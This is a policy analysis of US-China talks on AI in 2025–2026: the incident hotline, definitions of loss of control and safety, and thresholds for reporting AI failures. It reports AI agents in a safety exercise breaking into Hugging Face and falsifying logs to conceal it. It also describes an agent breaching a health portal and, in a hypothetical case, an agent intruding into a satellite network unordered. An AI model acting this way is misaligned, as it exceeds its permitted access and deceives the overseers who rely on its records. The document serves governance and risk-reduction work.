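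AI returned to the agenda because of Mythos, a model that the American company Anthropic revealed in April 2026. Mythos was so good at breaking into computer systems that Anthropic restricted access to it. According to the Los Angeles Times, shared alarm about the model led to quiet discussions before Trump's visit to Beijing in May. A senior American official told reporters that Washington wanted a channel for communicating about AI, but that nobody had yet decided what it would look like or how formal it would be.

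Trump and Xi met in Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026. On 19 May a Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, announced that they had agreed that their governments would hold talks on AI, as reported in Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). He gave no date and named no lead agency. The headline of the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the visit was about deals for American workers, farmers and industry.

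Specialists disagreed about how much this promise was worth. *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, a DigiChina forum at Stanford University, described the prospects of the new channels as uncertain. A commentary from Fudan University (2026) in Shanghai was more hopeful and credited the summit with making dialogue on AI more practical. Neither government announced a meeting in the next four months, which gave little support to the more hopeful view.

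### AI joins the trade talks

On 20 September 2026, He Lifeng met Bessent and the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, in New York for an eighth round of economic talks. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) mentions AI in only one sentence, at the end of a report on trade. Four days later, China's Commerce Ministry described the exchange as the first dialogue on AI under the economic and trade consultation mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Officials had therefore started a new series of talks, under different leadership and separate from the Geneva talks.

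Bessent gave more detail than the Chinese side. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reports that the American team proposed an alert system for AI incidents that threaten national security. According to *中美將於深圳重啟AI安全對話 商討風險管控與應急機制* (星島日報, 2026), an article in a Chinese-language newspaper in the United States, the two sides agreed on a formal channel with an emergency hotline and planned to meet again in Shenzhen in November. They hoped to agree on the main dangers, such as AI agents that escape control.

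Chinese officials in Geneva had called much the same danger academic, but by September 2026 it was harder to dismiss. During a safety exercise that July, nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, and falsified logs to hide what they were doing. Australia later reported that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health portal. VOA, the American government's international broadcaster, cites both cases as reasons for the new channel. But the published agenda comes from Bessent, and the Chinese accounts are too short to show whether Beijing now shares the concern or only agreed to hear about it.

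### Two texts from Washington

Xi paid a state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September, after which each government published a list of results. The AI passages in the two lists, both quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), are nearly identical. In both, the two countries establish a dialogue to exchange views on risks and benefits, plan another exchange, and agree to set up a bilateral communication channel for incidents.

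The most visible difference is what each side calls the technology. The White House used "super intelligence" (SI), the Trump administration's term for AI in general, and reported that both leaders had agreed to use it. The Chinese list uses "AI" throughout, although the Foreign Ministry said Beijing valued Washington's use of the new term, according to NDTV's *$30-Billion Tariff Cut, AI Dialogue*.

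The wording of the date also differs. The White House promised the next exchange "by November 2026", while the Chinese list schedules it "in November 2026". A meeting in October would have fit the American wording but not the Chinese.

Neither government defined what counts as an incident or named the people who would answer the line. It is also unclear what each side would have to tell the other (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). An official who learned in October that a Chinese agent had entered an American network could not have told from either text whether to expect a call.

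The Chinese list suggests that Beijing treats AI separately from military crisis communication. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists AI seventh, between cooperation against drugs and the loan of two giant pandas to the zoo in Atlanta. In a separate paragraph below the eight items, it reports that the two armed forces will conclude a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention as soon as possible, but it does not connect this to AI. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) also treats the AI channel and the military talks as separate results of the summit.

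Within days, officials had also described different goals for the dialogue. Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology adviser, wrote that it "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", as Stan reports. On 28 September Guo said that China wanted the United Nations to be the main channel for governing AI but was also willing to keep talking to Washington, according to Beijing Review's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). A line for reporting incidents could work despite this disagreement, but common rules for AI companies would be much harder to negotiate.

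### Shenzhen, and the session nobody has described

Bessent set out his hopes for the next round in a speech in New York on 10 November, at a dinner of the National Committee on US-China Relations, a private American group. He said the governments were establishing a direct channel to warn each other promptly about serious incidents. He also expected them to compare methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping "human judgment firmly in command", according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) from Sputnik, the Russian state news agency. *贝森特：美方将在深圳APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商“超级智能”* (2026), from 凤凰网, the website of Hong Kong's Phoenix Television, reports that he planned to raise these matters with the Chinese side in Shenzhen, where Pacific leaders were about to meet.

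Model testing was the most technical item yet on the public agenda. A test of whether a model can plan a cyberattack is useful both to people trying to prevent attacks and to people trying to build models that are better at them, so officials would have to decide how much of their testing methods to share.

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen for an hour on 19 November. In its official summary, Beijing called for more coordination on AI safety risks and for keeping the technology under human control, and did not mention chips (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). The next day, Bessent told CNBC that the leaders had agreed more specifically that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved" (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*).

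The Shenzhen understanding is a weaker kind of commitment than the one from Lima, whatever its wording turns out to mean. Both governments published the Lima sentence about nuclear weapons in 2024, but the Shenzhen one appeared in no written statement after the talks, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. The Chinese state news agency reported Xi as saying that the two countries should ensure AI "remains under human control", but the passage quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) does not mention military operations. The military part therefore rests on one American official's account of a private conversation. His account may well be right, but the Chinese military has no published text of the commitment to consult.

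It is also uncertain whether the AI dialogue itself met in November. The Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News reported in *中美人工智慧對話 登場* (2026) that the two governments had set the next round for 27 November, and that their teams had prepared for it in person and online as part of the economic talks. No other source at hand confirms that date, and no published account describes a separate AI session with its own delegations and agenda. Bessent was in Shenzhen and spoke with Chinese officials, so AI may have come up outside the leaders' meeting.

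A new US-Chinese working group on agriculture met in Beijing on 23 and 24 November, and on 25 November China's Commerce Ministry named the body, the dates and the subjects, as Anews' *China, US hold 1st farm trade talks under Board of Trade* (2026) reports. The group's parent body, the Board of Trade, had held its first meeting by video on 13 November. China readily announces working meetings that go well, so the lack of a similar notice is some evidence that the November exchange on AI was informal, was late or did not happen. The evidence is weak because both governments might prefer to keep a discussion of security incidents quiet.

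There is no public sign that anyone staffs the incident channel either. In the September texts, the two countries agreed "to establish" it. By the Shenzhen meeting, The Straits Times described only an agreement in principle to explore a way of notifying each other, with its scope and operation still unclear. Paul Triolo, a technology analyst at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, told VOA that both governments would first need to make their own AI companies report serious incidents, then agree on which ones to pass on, and would probably need technical staff. This work would take much longer than setting up a telephone line, which could be ready in a week.

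### Talking about AI through the Treasury

The choice of lead agency affects what officials can offer and what they know. Chhabra and Center came to Geneva to discuss safety and could not bargain over chips, but Yang's ministry wanted to protest about them. Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* describes Bessent as the lead American official on relations with China. He has far more to bargain with, and can discuss tariffs, minerals, chips and AI incidents with the same vice-premier in the same week.

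He also helps write the restrictions that China complains about. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department issued a rule to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American chips in data centres outside China. Mint reports that the Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote it. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, had forecast that by the end of 2027 China would get nearly a third of its advanced computing power by renting abroad and another 7 per cent through smuggled chips, according to The Straits Times' *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga*. The rule could deprive Chinese AI companies of a large part of the computing power they were counting on, depending on how strictly Washington enforces it.

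Beijing threatened countermeasures and called the rule a violation of what the two presidents had agreed. But it did not cancel the summit, and on 24 November it extended the pause on its own export restrictions on gallium, germanium and antimony, metals that American chip and weapons makers need. Economic talks give both sides frequent reasons to return, because they have deadlines, such as the expiry of the current trade truce on 10 January 2027, and results that each leader can announce. An AI dialogue scheduled alongside them is less likely to lapse through neglect, which is roughly what happened after Geneva.

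But linking an incident channel to trade also lets either government withhold information as leverage. China could offer to report incidents in return for easier access to chips, or stop reporting them after a new American restriction. Washington could do the same with information about its models. The channel would then be least dependable when relations are at their worst, which is when it is most needed. The governments could reduce this danger by agreeing to keep the channel open regardless of tariffs, but they have published no such promise.

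The armed forces appear to be absent from the dialogue, which is a more serious weakness where nuclear escalation is concerned. Public accounts of the 2026 AI dialogue mention ministers and officials for trade and finance, but no defence ministry or military command. When a false intelligence report nearly led American forces to board a Chinese ship, the people who knew about the mistake worked in special operations and intelligence. For the incident channel to have helped, they would have had to tell the Treasury about a secret operation, and the Treasury would then have had to telephone a Chinese vice-premier who does not command any ships.

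The same problem would arise if the invented state of Norra called Sund about the AI agent in Sund's satellite network. Sund would first ask whether Norra's navy was about to exploit the intrusion, and a Norran finance official could not answer without help from the admirals. The problem is particularly acute for China because the PLA answers to the Central Military Commission, a Communist Party body that Xi chairs and on which He Lifeng does not sit. Somebody would also have to turn the Shenzhen understanding into orders for military units, which neither the Treasury nor a vice-premier for the economy can do.

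Beijing may want this division of labour. *Visit Chalks Out Path to More Stability*, a Chinese state-media supplement in the Los Angeles Times, reports that Foreign Minister Wang Yi said diplomats should coordinate, the armed forces should keep up their own regular dialogue, and the economic departments should strengthen their contacts. The division is defensible because a civilian channel might survive a quarrel that closes a military one, such as the dispute over Taiwan that led Beijing to cut its military contacts in 2022. Civilian officials can also discuss a rogue commercial AI agent without revealing anything about their forces.

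The two channels would still have to connect. Melanie Sisson of Brookings told VOA that the leaders of both countries should hear quickly about any incident that affected nuclear command or similarly critical systems. That would require a rule for when economic officials hand over to military ones, and the military memorandum would be a natural place for it. In September the armed forces had agreed only to conclude that memorandum as soon as possible.

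### What unofficial talks contributed

Brookings and Tsinghua University began a series of talks on AI in national security in 2019, four years before the two presidents discussed AI at Woodside. The talks gave former officials and scholars from both countries time to learn how the other side used basic terms.

Scientists who study advanced AI have also met separately. In March 2024, Chinese and Western researchers gathered in Beijing for the International Dialogues on AI Safety and agreed on a list of red lines. They wanted no AI system to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval, and they warned against systems that carry out serious cyberattacks or deceive the people who test them. Andrew Yao, one of China's most respected computer scientists, signed the list. If the American accounts are right, Chinese officials in Geneva two months later called the same kind of danger academic,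 which suggests that the experts' agreement had either not reached them or not convinced them.

By the autumn of 2026 the official agenda had moved much closer to the scientists' list and included runaway agents and the testing of models before release. Mythos and the attack on Hugging Face are a simpler explanation for this shift than the unofficial talks, since they alarmed people who had never attended such a meeting. Track 2's more plausible contribution was that both countries already had specialists who knew each other and had workable proposals when politicians became interested. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua, for instance, now comments publicly on how to make the official agreements work. The official channel still lacks most of its details, and experts could draft and test them while ministers negotiate over tariffs.

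### Are the talks worth having?

American critics mainly fear that the United States will lose its lead because of talks. Aalok Mehta, who directs an AI centre at the Washington think tank CSIS, told the Los Angeles Times in May 2026 that almost no US policymakers supported formal discussions with China on AI governance, because they saw a winner-take-all race. According to the newspaper, such critics expect Beijing to win concessions by pleading that it is behind, as many in Washington think it did when it joined the World Trade Organization and when it negotiated with the Obama administration over cyberattacks. Remler, who attended the Geneva talks, wants the administration to keep its expectations modest and to put American interests first.

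The Trump administration tightened the chip rules in the same week that it met Xi in November 2026, which counts against the strongest version of this fear. A country could also warn that an agent has escaped without revealing how the agent was built. The critics have a better case against exchanging test methods, which carries more risk. However, former American officials quoted in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) think that safety talks give Washington valuable insight into China's progress, risks and vulnerabilities. That is a good reason for Americans to attend, but Chinese officials can read the argument too, and it is unlikely to make them more open.

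Chinese suspicion mirrors the American fear. If Beijing believes that Washington wants to slow it down, it will see each new chip rule as evidence and each proposal for safety limits as part of the same plan. *‘Respect, fairness, reciprocity’*, in the Hindustan Times, paraphrases Xi as telling Trump in September that the two countries should draw on each other's strengths in AI "rather than guard against each other". The United States has responded with further precautions against China. An incident channel is the easiest measure to accept under these conditions because it is reciprocal and limits neither country's capabilities. By the same reasoning, China will resist anything that would lock in the present American lead.

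Another complaint is that the Shenzhen understanding would be hard to enforce. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that neither government has explained how it would work or how anyone would monitor it. If one side let software launch a major operation, the other might never find out, and there is no agreed penalty it could impose. Enforcement matters less for the incident channel. A government whose companies have lost control of an agent has its own reason to call, because the victim may otherwise mistake the intrusion for a deliberate attack. It has much less reason to report a failure it thinks it can hide, so the channel will probably carry warnings about incidents that somebody would have noticed anyway, though even those could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding.

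Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former National Security Council official, takes a position between the two camps. He thinks September's modest results may be close to the most the relationship allows, because China is close enough behind the United States to believe it can catch up. But he also told a panel that dialogue could help both governments understand the risks and serve as a confidence-building measure, according to VOA. This seems the most reasonable view on the present evidence. Washington has given up little in the talks so far, and critics who say the talks have achieved almost nothing cannot consistently claim that it has given up a great deal.

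The hardest objection to answer is that Beijing suspends talks when relations worsen. It broke off military contacts in 2022, and in July 2024 it halted arms control talks to protest American arms sales to Taiwan. Triolo thinks an incident channel could stay useful in a tense period if both sides trust it to protect sensitive information. The dialogue appears to have survived a mild test, the chip rule of November 2026, but a crisis over Taiwan would be a much harder one.

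For now, the arrangement depends heavily on Trump and Xi. Trump told Xi in Shenzhen, "As long as you and I are in charge ..." Sun told The Straits Times that frequent summits become valuable when they build institutions that can settle disputes without the presidents. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in December at the Group of 20 summit in Miami, where they could announce who will answer the incident channel and when it will open.

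## Why do the two governments disagree about what the risk is?

American and Chinese officials use "AI risk" to mean at least five dangers. People may lose control of a system, criminals or terrorists may misuse it, a military program may lead one government to misjudge the other, AI may undermine a country's political order, or a rival may deny a country the technology. Both governments worry about most of these but rank them differently, partly because each prefers a definition under which the other side would have to do more.

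### Which government stresses which danger

In Geneva in May 2024, the American delegation's main complaint was that China was doing harm with AI, while the Chinese delegation's was that the United States was keeping AI from others. The Americans raised "the misuse of AI" by China and others, as Keaten and Chan (2024) reported in *In first AI dialogue, US cites ‘misuse’ of AI by China*. Bloomberg's *Seven Hours in Geneva Hotel Highlight US-China Struggle on AI* (2024) reported that this included uses that could encroach on human rights, and that the Chinese complaints ranged from chips to limits on American investment. In its official account, carried in Pakistan Today's *China, US engage in in-depth, professional and constructive exchanges on AI* (2024), Beijing asked for AI to be safe and also fair, which in Chinese diplomacy largely means having access to it.

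By the autumn of 2026 American officials were using "misuse" differently. Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance* reported that Bessent's list of possible subjects included AI agents that nobody can control and the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to non-state actors. According to Sputnik's Chinese service, Xi Jinping told Donald Trump in September that their countries should work together to prevent misuse. Beijing can discuss misuse by terrorist groups much more comfortably than misuse by the Chinese police.

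Positions on loss of control have also moved. In Geneva, Chinese officials reportedly called it an academic worry, but China's AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, official guidance from 2025, does not rule out that AI could suddenly become far more capable, copy itself and compete with humans for control. Xi called for human control of AI in September and November 2026. Trump has repeatedly dismissed fears that AI could threaten humanity, according to AFP's *China says it ‘respects’ Trump’s ‘super intelligence’ switch from AI*, but his Treasury secretary put runaway agents on the agenda.

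The two governments sound closest on military miscalculation. In a 2021 position paper on military AI, quoted by War on the Rocks, China warned of strategic miscalculation, lost trust, escalation and damage to the global strategic balance. Bessent said on 10 November 2026 that the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). China's list is broader than Bessent's phrase because it includes harm from American technology that works as intended, which can upset the strategic balance without any misunderstanding.

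Threats to political order are harder to discuss. War on the Rocks notes that China counts dangers to the regime and the Communist Party among AI's security risks. By that definition, an American chatbot that gave Chinese users an accurate history of the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests would be a danger, while an American official would think it was working as intended. The two governments have some common ground on deepfakes, since a forged video of a leader could harm either country. In 2024, Brookings proposed that they agree on how to clarify where such videos came from. The AI passages in the September 2026 texts do not mention the subject.

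The complaint about being denied the technology is still mainly Chinese. In *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026), Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University objects to Washington's habit of treating export controls, investment restrictions and technology alliances as national security matters. On the American side, the fear is of being overtaken. Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. A better definition of risk cannot reconcile these positions, because Washington wants to keep its lead and Beijing wants to close it.

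Another Tsinghua scholar, Dong (2025), argues in *What is artificial intelligence's greatest risk?* that choosing a definition of AI risk is itself a form of competition, in which states and companies promote the risks that suit them. According to Dong, American talk of existential danger from the most advanced models makes American companies look indispensable to any solution, while China's description of AI safety as a global public good supports its case against Western dominance. This account of the American position is dated, since the Trump administration now talks much less about existential danger. Dong's suspicion is still useful, because when one government proposes a definition, the other will ask who would have to change their behaviour under it.

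### Safety, security and *anquan*

Translation conceals some of these differences. English speakers usually separate safety, meaning protection against accidents, from security, meaning protection against enemies and intruders. The Chinese word *anquan* covers both. For example, the standards committee TC260 issued China's first AI framework, the *AI Safety Governance Framework Version 1.0* (2024). The framework's English title uses "safety" and the committee's English name uses "cybersecurity", but both Chinese names use *anquan*.

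Translators choose the English word from context, and their choices vary. After the Shenzhen meeting in November 2026, EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reported that Xi called for action against AI "security risks", but its headline used "safety". An American reader could take "security risks" to mean hackers and spies and "safety" to mean faulty software.

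This could cause trouble in the planned exchange on model testing. An American official who offers to compare safety tests may be thinking about whether a model deceives its evaluators. Framework 2.0 describes safety guardrails that also cover data leaks, malicious instructions and whether a model's output complies with the rules, which in China include political rules. If a Chinese team brought tests for all of these, the Americans might mistakenly think it was changing the subject.

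Language explains only part of the disagreement. Chinese speakers can specify an accident or an attack, and experienced interpreters know to ask which one is meant. English usage also shifts with politics, as when Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in 2025. The word *anquan* makes disagreements easy to miss, but it did not create the one over chips.

### Two glossaries instead of one

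The most sustained attempt to clarify how the two sides define key terms is the unofficial dialogue between Brookings and Tsinghua CISS. In Munich in February 2024, the two teams discussed their first six terms, which included autonomous weapons systems and lethality. They compared definitions that their governments' agencies had already published instead of seeking a compromise, which would have hidden the differences that officials most needed to see.

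Each team published its own glossary later that year. In February 2025 they moved on to risk, proposing 20 terms and exchanging definitions of nine, according to Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part I)* (2025). The Chinese team did not publish its entry on loss of control until December 2025, and the American team added one term, evidently the same one, the following month.

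In Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms* (2024), loss of control means that humans cannot direct or oversee an AI system, for example because it deceives them or copies itself. Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025) reports that Chinese writing on AI has no established definition of the term. It proposes that control is lost if a system fails to pursue the goals people intended, or if people cannot effectively supervise it and intervene.

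The part about intended goals makes the Chinese definition much broader. The chatbot that mistook a Chinese ship's cargo for nuclear components did not do what the analyst wanted, so it would meet this definition even though the analyst could have closed the program at any moment. Under the American definition, the chatbot's mistake would only be an error.

The Chinese entry, which draws on Framework 2.0, also treats terrorists' access to knowledge about nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons as a loss of control. Americans would usually call this misuse. If the two governments held a session on loss of control, the United States might send experts on runaway agents while China sent counter-terrorism officials.

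Li Qiang, the specialist in military law who wrote the Chinese entry, suggests borrowing two tests that lawyers use to decide whether a state controls an armed group. For "overall control", a state must organise, coordinate or plan the group's military actions as well as support it. For "effective control", it must have given direct orders for the act in question. In the invented case of the Norran company whose agent broke into a satellite operator's network in Sund, the company equipped the agent and set its task, so it might have had overall control. It lacked effective control because nobody ordered the break-in. If Norra and Sund used different tests, they could agree on every fact but disagree about whether anyone was in control.

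The glossaries also differ on autonomous weapons. The Americans use the Pentagon's definition, which includes weapons that an operator can override. Tsinghua CISS's *Interim Findings on Artificial Intelligence Terms* (2024) follows a Chinese government paper that divides autonomous weapons into acceptable and unacceptable. A weapon is unacceptable only if it is lethal, operates without human intervention for its whole mission, cannot be stopped, kills regardless of target or circumstances, and learns in ways that people cannot predict.

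The drone that sank Sund's ferry fits the Pentagon's definition. But if Norra could have recalled it, it would fall outside China's category of unacceptable weapons. Almost any weapon that a sensible commander would want also falls outside that category, so China could support a ban on unacceptable autonomous weapons and give up very little. The Pentagon's definition identifies weapons that must be designed to let commanders exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment", but it does not ban any.

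The American experts define a catastrophic risk as the risk of an event that would permanently harm at least 20 per cent of a nation's population, or make at least half of its infrastructure or liveable environment unusable. The United States has about 340 million people, so a nuclear attack that killed 30 million of them would fall well below the population threshold. Two governments trying to prevent a war need to discuss disasters much smaller than those the definition covers, so its numbers do not make it more useful for that purpose.

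Brookings stresses that none of its definitions is official, and there is no public evidence that either government has adopted one. The definitions are mainly useful as a warning, because an official who reads both glossaries before a meeting will know which words the two sides only appear to agree on and can ask about them.

### Does "super intelligence" mean AI?

The dispute over the technology's name is easier to resolve. On 22 September 2026, Trump announced that his administration would call AI "super intelligence" in official communications. He thought the word "artificial" made intelligence sound "fake", according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). The White House said Xi had agreed to the term, but Trump claimed on social media only that Xi "seemed to like" it.

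Beijing seems content to let each president use his own term. When reporters asked about the American term, which the Chinese list of results had not used, the Foreign Ministry replied that China respected Washington's choice (Xinhua, *China respects U.S. choice on what term to use for artificial intelligence*, 2026). The ministry did not say whether Xi had agreed to anything. In November, its account of the Shenzhen meeting said Trump called for cooperation on "super intelligence" but used "AI" in reporting Xi's remarks.

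The choice of term could affect what the incident channel covers. For now the two texts have the same scope, because the Trump administration uses "superintelligence" for AI in general. But researchers normally reserve the word for systems that far surpass humans at nearly everything. Under that definition, the American text would exclude a faulty target classifier, the chatbot that misread a cargo list and perhaps every system that exists today, while the Chinese text would include them all.

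A later administration could treat the two terms as different if it returned to the usual meaning, and so could an official who wanted an excuse not to report an embarrassing failure. The governments could prevent this by stating in one sentence that the terms are equivalent.

The episode is also a reason for caution about other American accounts of what Xi has accepted, including Bessent's account of the Shenzhen understanding.

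### One worry under five definitions

How a government defines risk affects which officials attend a meeting, what evidence they bring and what they would accept as a remedy. Qi Haotian (2025) of Peking University argues in *超越二元论* ("Beyond dualism") that states' relations over AI depend on how serious a risk is and how easily they can identify it. Depending on both, states may regulate, develop the technology together, race or keep their distance. When they perceive the seriousness differently, they also differ in their willingness to cooperate.

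Chinese researchers fear that American AI could locate China's nuclear missiles, although nobody has shown that it can find the mobile or hidden ones. Whether the talks would address this fear depends on how risk is defined. If risk means loss of control, they would not, because software that finds a launcher for the analyst who asked for it is under control. The subject would come up only if something else went wrong, for example if an AI agent broke into a Chinese military network to look for launchers without orders.

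Misuse by third parties does not cover the case either, since the American armed forces are the intended users. China could call the search itself a misuse, in the sense the Americans gave the word in Geneva, but Washington would call it ordinary intelligence work. If someone stole the software and sold it to another of China's rivals, Beijing would have grounds for talks about theft and proliferation, but still none for objecting to the American programme.

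If Beijing's concern is political order, it may see its nuclear force as part of what protects Communist Party rule. That would make the talks matter more but give American officials nothing to offer. If the concern is access to technology, Chinese officials could argue that the chips they cannot buy under American export controls would help them hide their missiles or track American forces in return. Washington would probably take that as a reason to keep the controls.

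The worry is most clearly a subject for talks when it means military miscalculation. The two governments could agree in advance to announce certain exercises, or explain how they interpret movements such as the dispersal of Sund's missiles, so that Norra doesn't mistake it for preparation to fire. They could do this without revealing what the software can find. The American experts' definition of an "out of control AI-powered military crisis" fits this meaning well because it includes situations in which governments cannot tell which of their own actions will escalate a conflict, even if every machine works as designed.

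Bessent's word "misunderstanding" would cover that conversation but leave out the harder part of the Chinese fear. If American software became accurate enough to expose most of China's missiles, Beijing would be correct about its own vulnerability. Under China's 2021 paper, which raises concern for the strategic balance, this would be a matter for negotiation. Washington would see the capability as an advantage won in ordinary competition, and giving it up would require arms control, which is not on the published agenda.

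The Chinese experts Ding Yi and Jiang Tianjiao (2025) argue in *美国军备人工智能化对中美战略稳定的冲击* that American military AI could encourage a pre-emptive nuclear strike and set off an arms race. They want China to look for common ground with the United States while building up its own AI-enabled forces. Chinese officials might hesitate to raise the subject in detail, because asking to protect a particular type of missile would reveal that it was vulnerable.

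A further difficulty is that China has already argued in its government paper on autonomous weapons that autonomy outside the "killing chain", for example in reconnaissance drones, raises no humanitarian concerns. The argument concerns the laws of war, not nuclear deterrence, and the paper counts observation as part of the chain when a weapon is involved. Still, an American negotiator could quote the passage to defend software that only searches satellite images.

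### Should definitions come first?

The two governments have good reason to settle definitions before making promises. CNAS's *Catalyzing Crisis* (2024) warns that confusion over how to define and distinguish severe AI hazards could keep policymakers from seeing what each one means for national security. Between rivals, this confusion can also damage trust. Suppose both governments promise to prevent loss of control. Washington might expect Beijing to contain runaway agents, while Beijing might expect Washington to stop American models from teaching terrorists about weapons. Each government could then accuse the other of cheating even if both had kept the promise as they understood it.

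The argument for vagueness is that talks might never begin without it. At their Beijing summit in May 2026, Trump and Xi agreed on a "constructive relationship of strategic stability". In *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing*, Liu calls the result "a mutually useful ambiguity", because it let Washington advertise deals and Beijing advertise a doctrine. According to the Greek newspaper To Vima, Xi wanted a predictable relationship in which Washington does not impede China's rise. But the American glossary defines strategic stability as an impermanent condition in which neither side has a rational incentive to use military force against the other. If the presidents had insisted on one meaning, they might not have promised AI talks at the same summit.

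The experts' experience also counts against waiting. They needed nearly two years to publish their definitions, even though they spoke for no government and were not trying to agree on common wording. Yet by early 2024, before publishing any glossary, they had agreed that humans must make the final decision to use nuclear weapons. Biden and Xi affirmed much the same principle that November.

The ambiguity of "stability" helped both leaders in May, but it also left plenty of room for later disputes. When the United States tightened its chip rules in November 2026, Beijing called this a violation of what the presidents had agreed. The complaint makes sense if stability means that Washington does not hold China back, but the chip rules have little to do with stability if it means that neither side has a reason to attack. Beijing may, however, have had another commitment in mind.

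The two governments would do better to leave the purpose of the talks vague and define precisely anything a person has to carry out. Presidents can leave "strategic stability" undefined for years, but a duty officer who learns that a drone has attacked the wrong ship needs to know within minutes whether to call the other government. Sun Chenghao, writing in Xiao and colleagues, similarly suggests building on the existing principle of human control over nuclear weapons and letting Track 2 experts begin defining which other strategic systems it should cover.

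Officials could also agree on specific cases before they agree on whether to call them matters of safety, security or loss of control. For example, they could decide which of these they would want to hear about: a runaway agent in a satellite network, a drone that mistakes a ferry for a warship, or a false report about a ship's cargo. This would not settle the argument over software that finds missiles, because there the two governments understand each other fairly well and want different things.

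## Which AI failures should one government report to the other?

Even a good list of agreed cases will miss some failures, so the two governments also need a threshold that duty officers can use to decide which incidents are serious enough to report. They have not published one, and according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026), no public statement explains what either side should do after an alert.

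American specialists disagree about which AI failures governments should report to each other. Paul Triolo told VOA that a likely trigger would be an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of Brookings expected the governments to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. An agent that entered the hospital's network and left without causing harm would meet Triolo's test but not Chan's.

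### What a threshold has to settle

A reporting threshold has to specify which causes count, how severe an incident must be, whether it must affect another country, and whether near misses count.

An AI system may cause harm by accident, because a criminal misuses it or because a state attacks with it. Elmgren and Koh's *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* proposes a channel for dangers that both governments share, including malfunctions, loss of control, theft by third parties and misuse by non-state groups. It leaves clearly hostile acts attributed to a state to other mechanisms. This is sensible, since no government will use a hotline to admit to spying. But the victim rarely knows the cause in the first few hours. If Sund could call only about accidents, it would have to work out whether Norra had meant its agent to break into the satellite operator before it could ask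 about the break-in. A government can reasonably decide what to volunteer based on the cause of an incident, but the other government should be free to ask about any incident.

Deaths and financial losses are poor guides to the risk of nuclear escalation, though they are the easiest measures of severity. The break-in at Sund's satellite operator might cost almost nothing and still convince Sund's leaders that a strike was coming. Tom's Hardware's *US and China propose hotline to de-escalate AI threats* describes a more suitable test, under which a government would warn the other if an autonomous system had done something that could be mistaken for an attack. Al-Sayed (2026), in *Can the United States and China Manage AI Risks*, notes that the 2022 US nuclear policy review left open a nuclear response to some non-nuclear attacks with strategic effects, which may include cyberattacks. A harmless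 intrusion that looked like the start of such an attack would therefore be worth reporting.

Limiting reports to failures that affect the other country keeps the number of calls down, but it can exclude too much. Ruhl (2024), in *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline*, imagines that China learns of an AI system in a third country's laboratory that is accumulating money on stock markets and trying to reach critical infrastructure. Neither China nor the United States has suffered harm yet, but both would want to know. A rule that also covered likely effects on the other country would include this case.

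Near misses are the hardest to define because there are so many of them. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, count events that could have caused harm as well as those that did. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, are more selective, and argue for raising the alarm before any harm has occurred if three conditions hold: there is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible harm is likely without action, and nobody can see both the source of the danger and the damage. The case of Norra's agent during the blockade meets all three. It meets the third because the company can see what its agent is doing but not what the satellite traffic means to Sund, while Sund can see the intrusion but not the instructions behind it.

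### Definitions already in use

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy democracies, has the broadest of the established definitions of an AI incident. The OECD's *Name it to tame it* defines an incident as an event or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly leads to harm. The harm may be to people's health, critical infrastructure, property, communities or the environment, or it may be a violation of human rights or of laws protecting fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights. An event that could lead to harm is called a hazard. Copyright infringement by a chatbot is therefore an incident, while an agent almost shutting down a power grid is only a hazard.

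This is almost the opposite of what nuclear powers need from a communication line. The OECD's separate term for a serious hazard is a better starting point. techUK, a British trade association, quotes the definition as an event that "could plausibly lead to a serious AI incident or AI disaster". China is not an OECD member and would probably object to the part about human rights.

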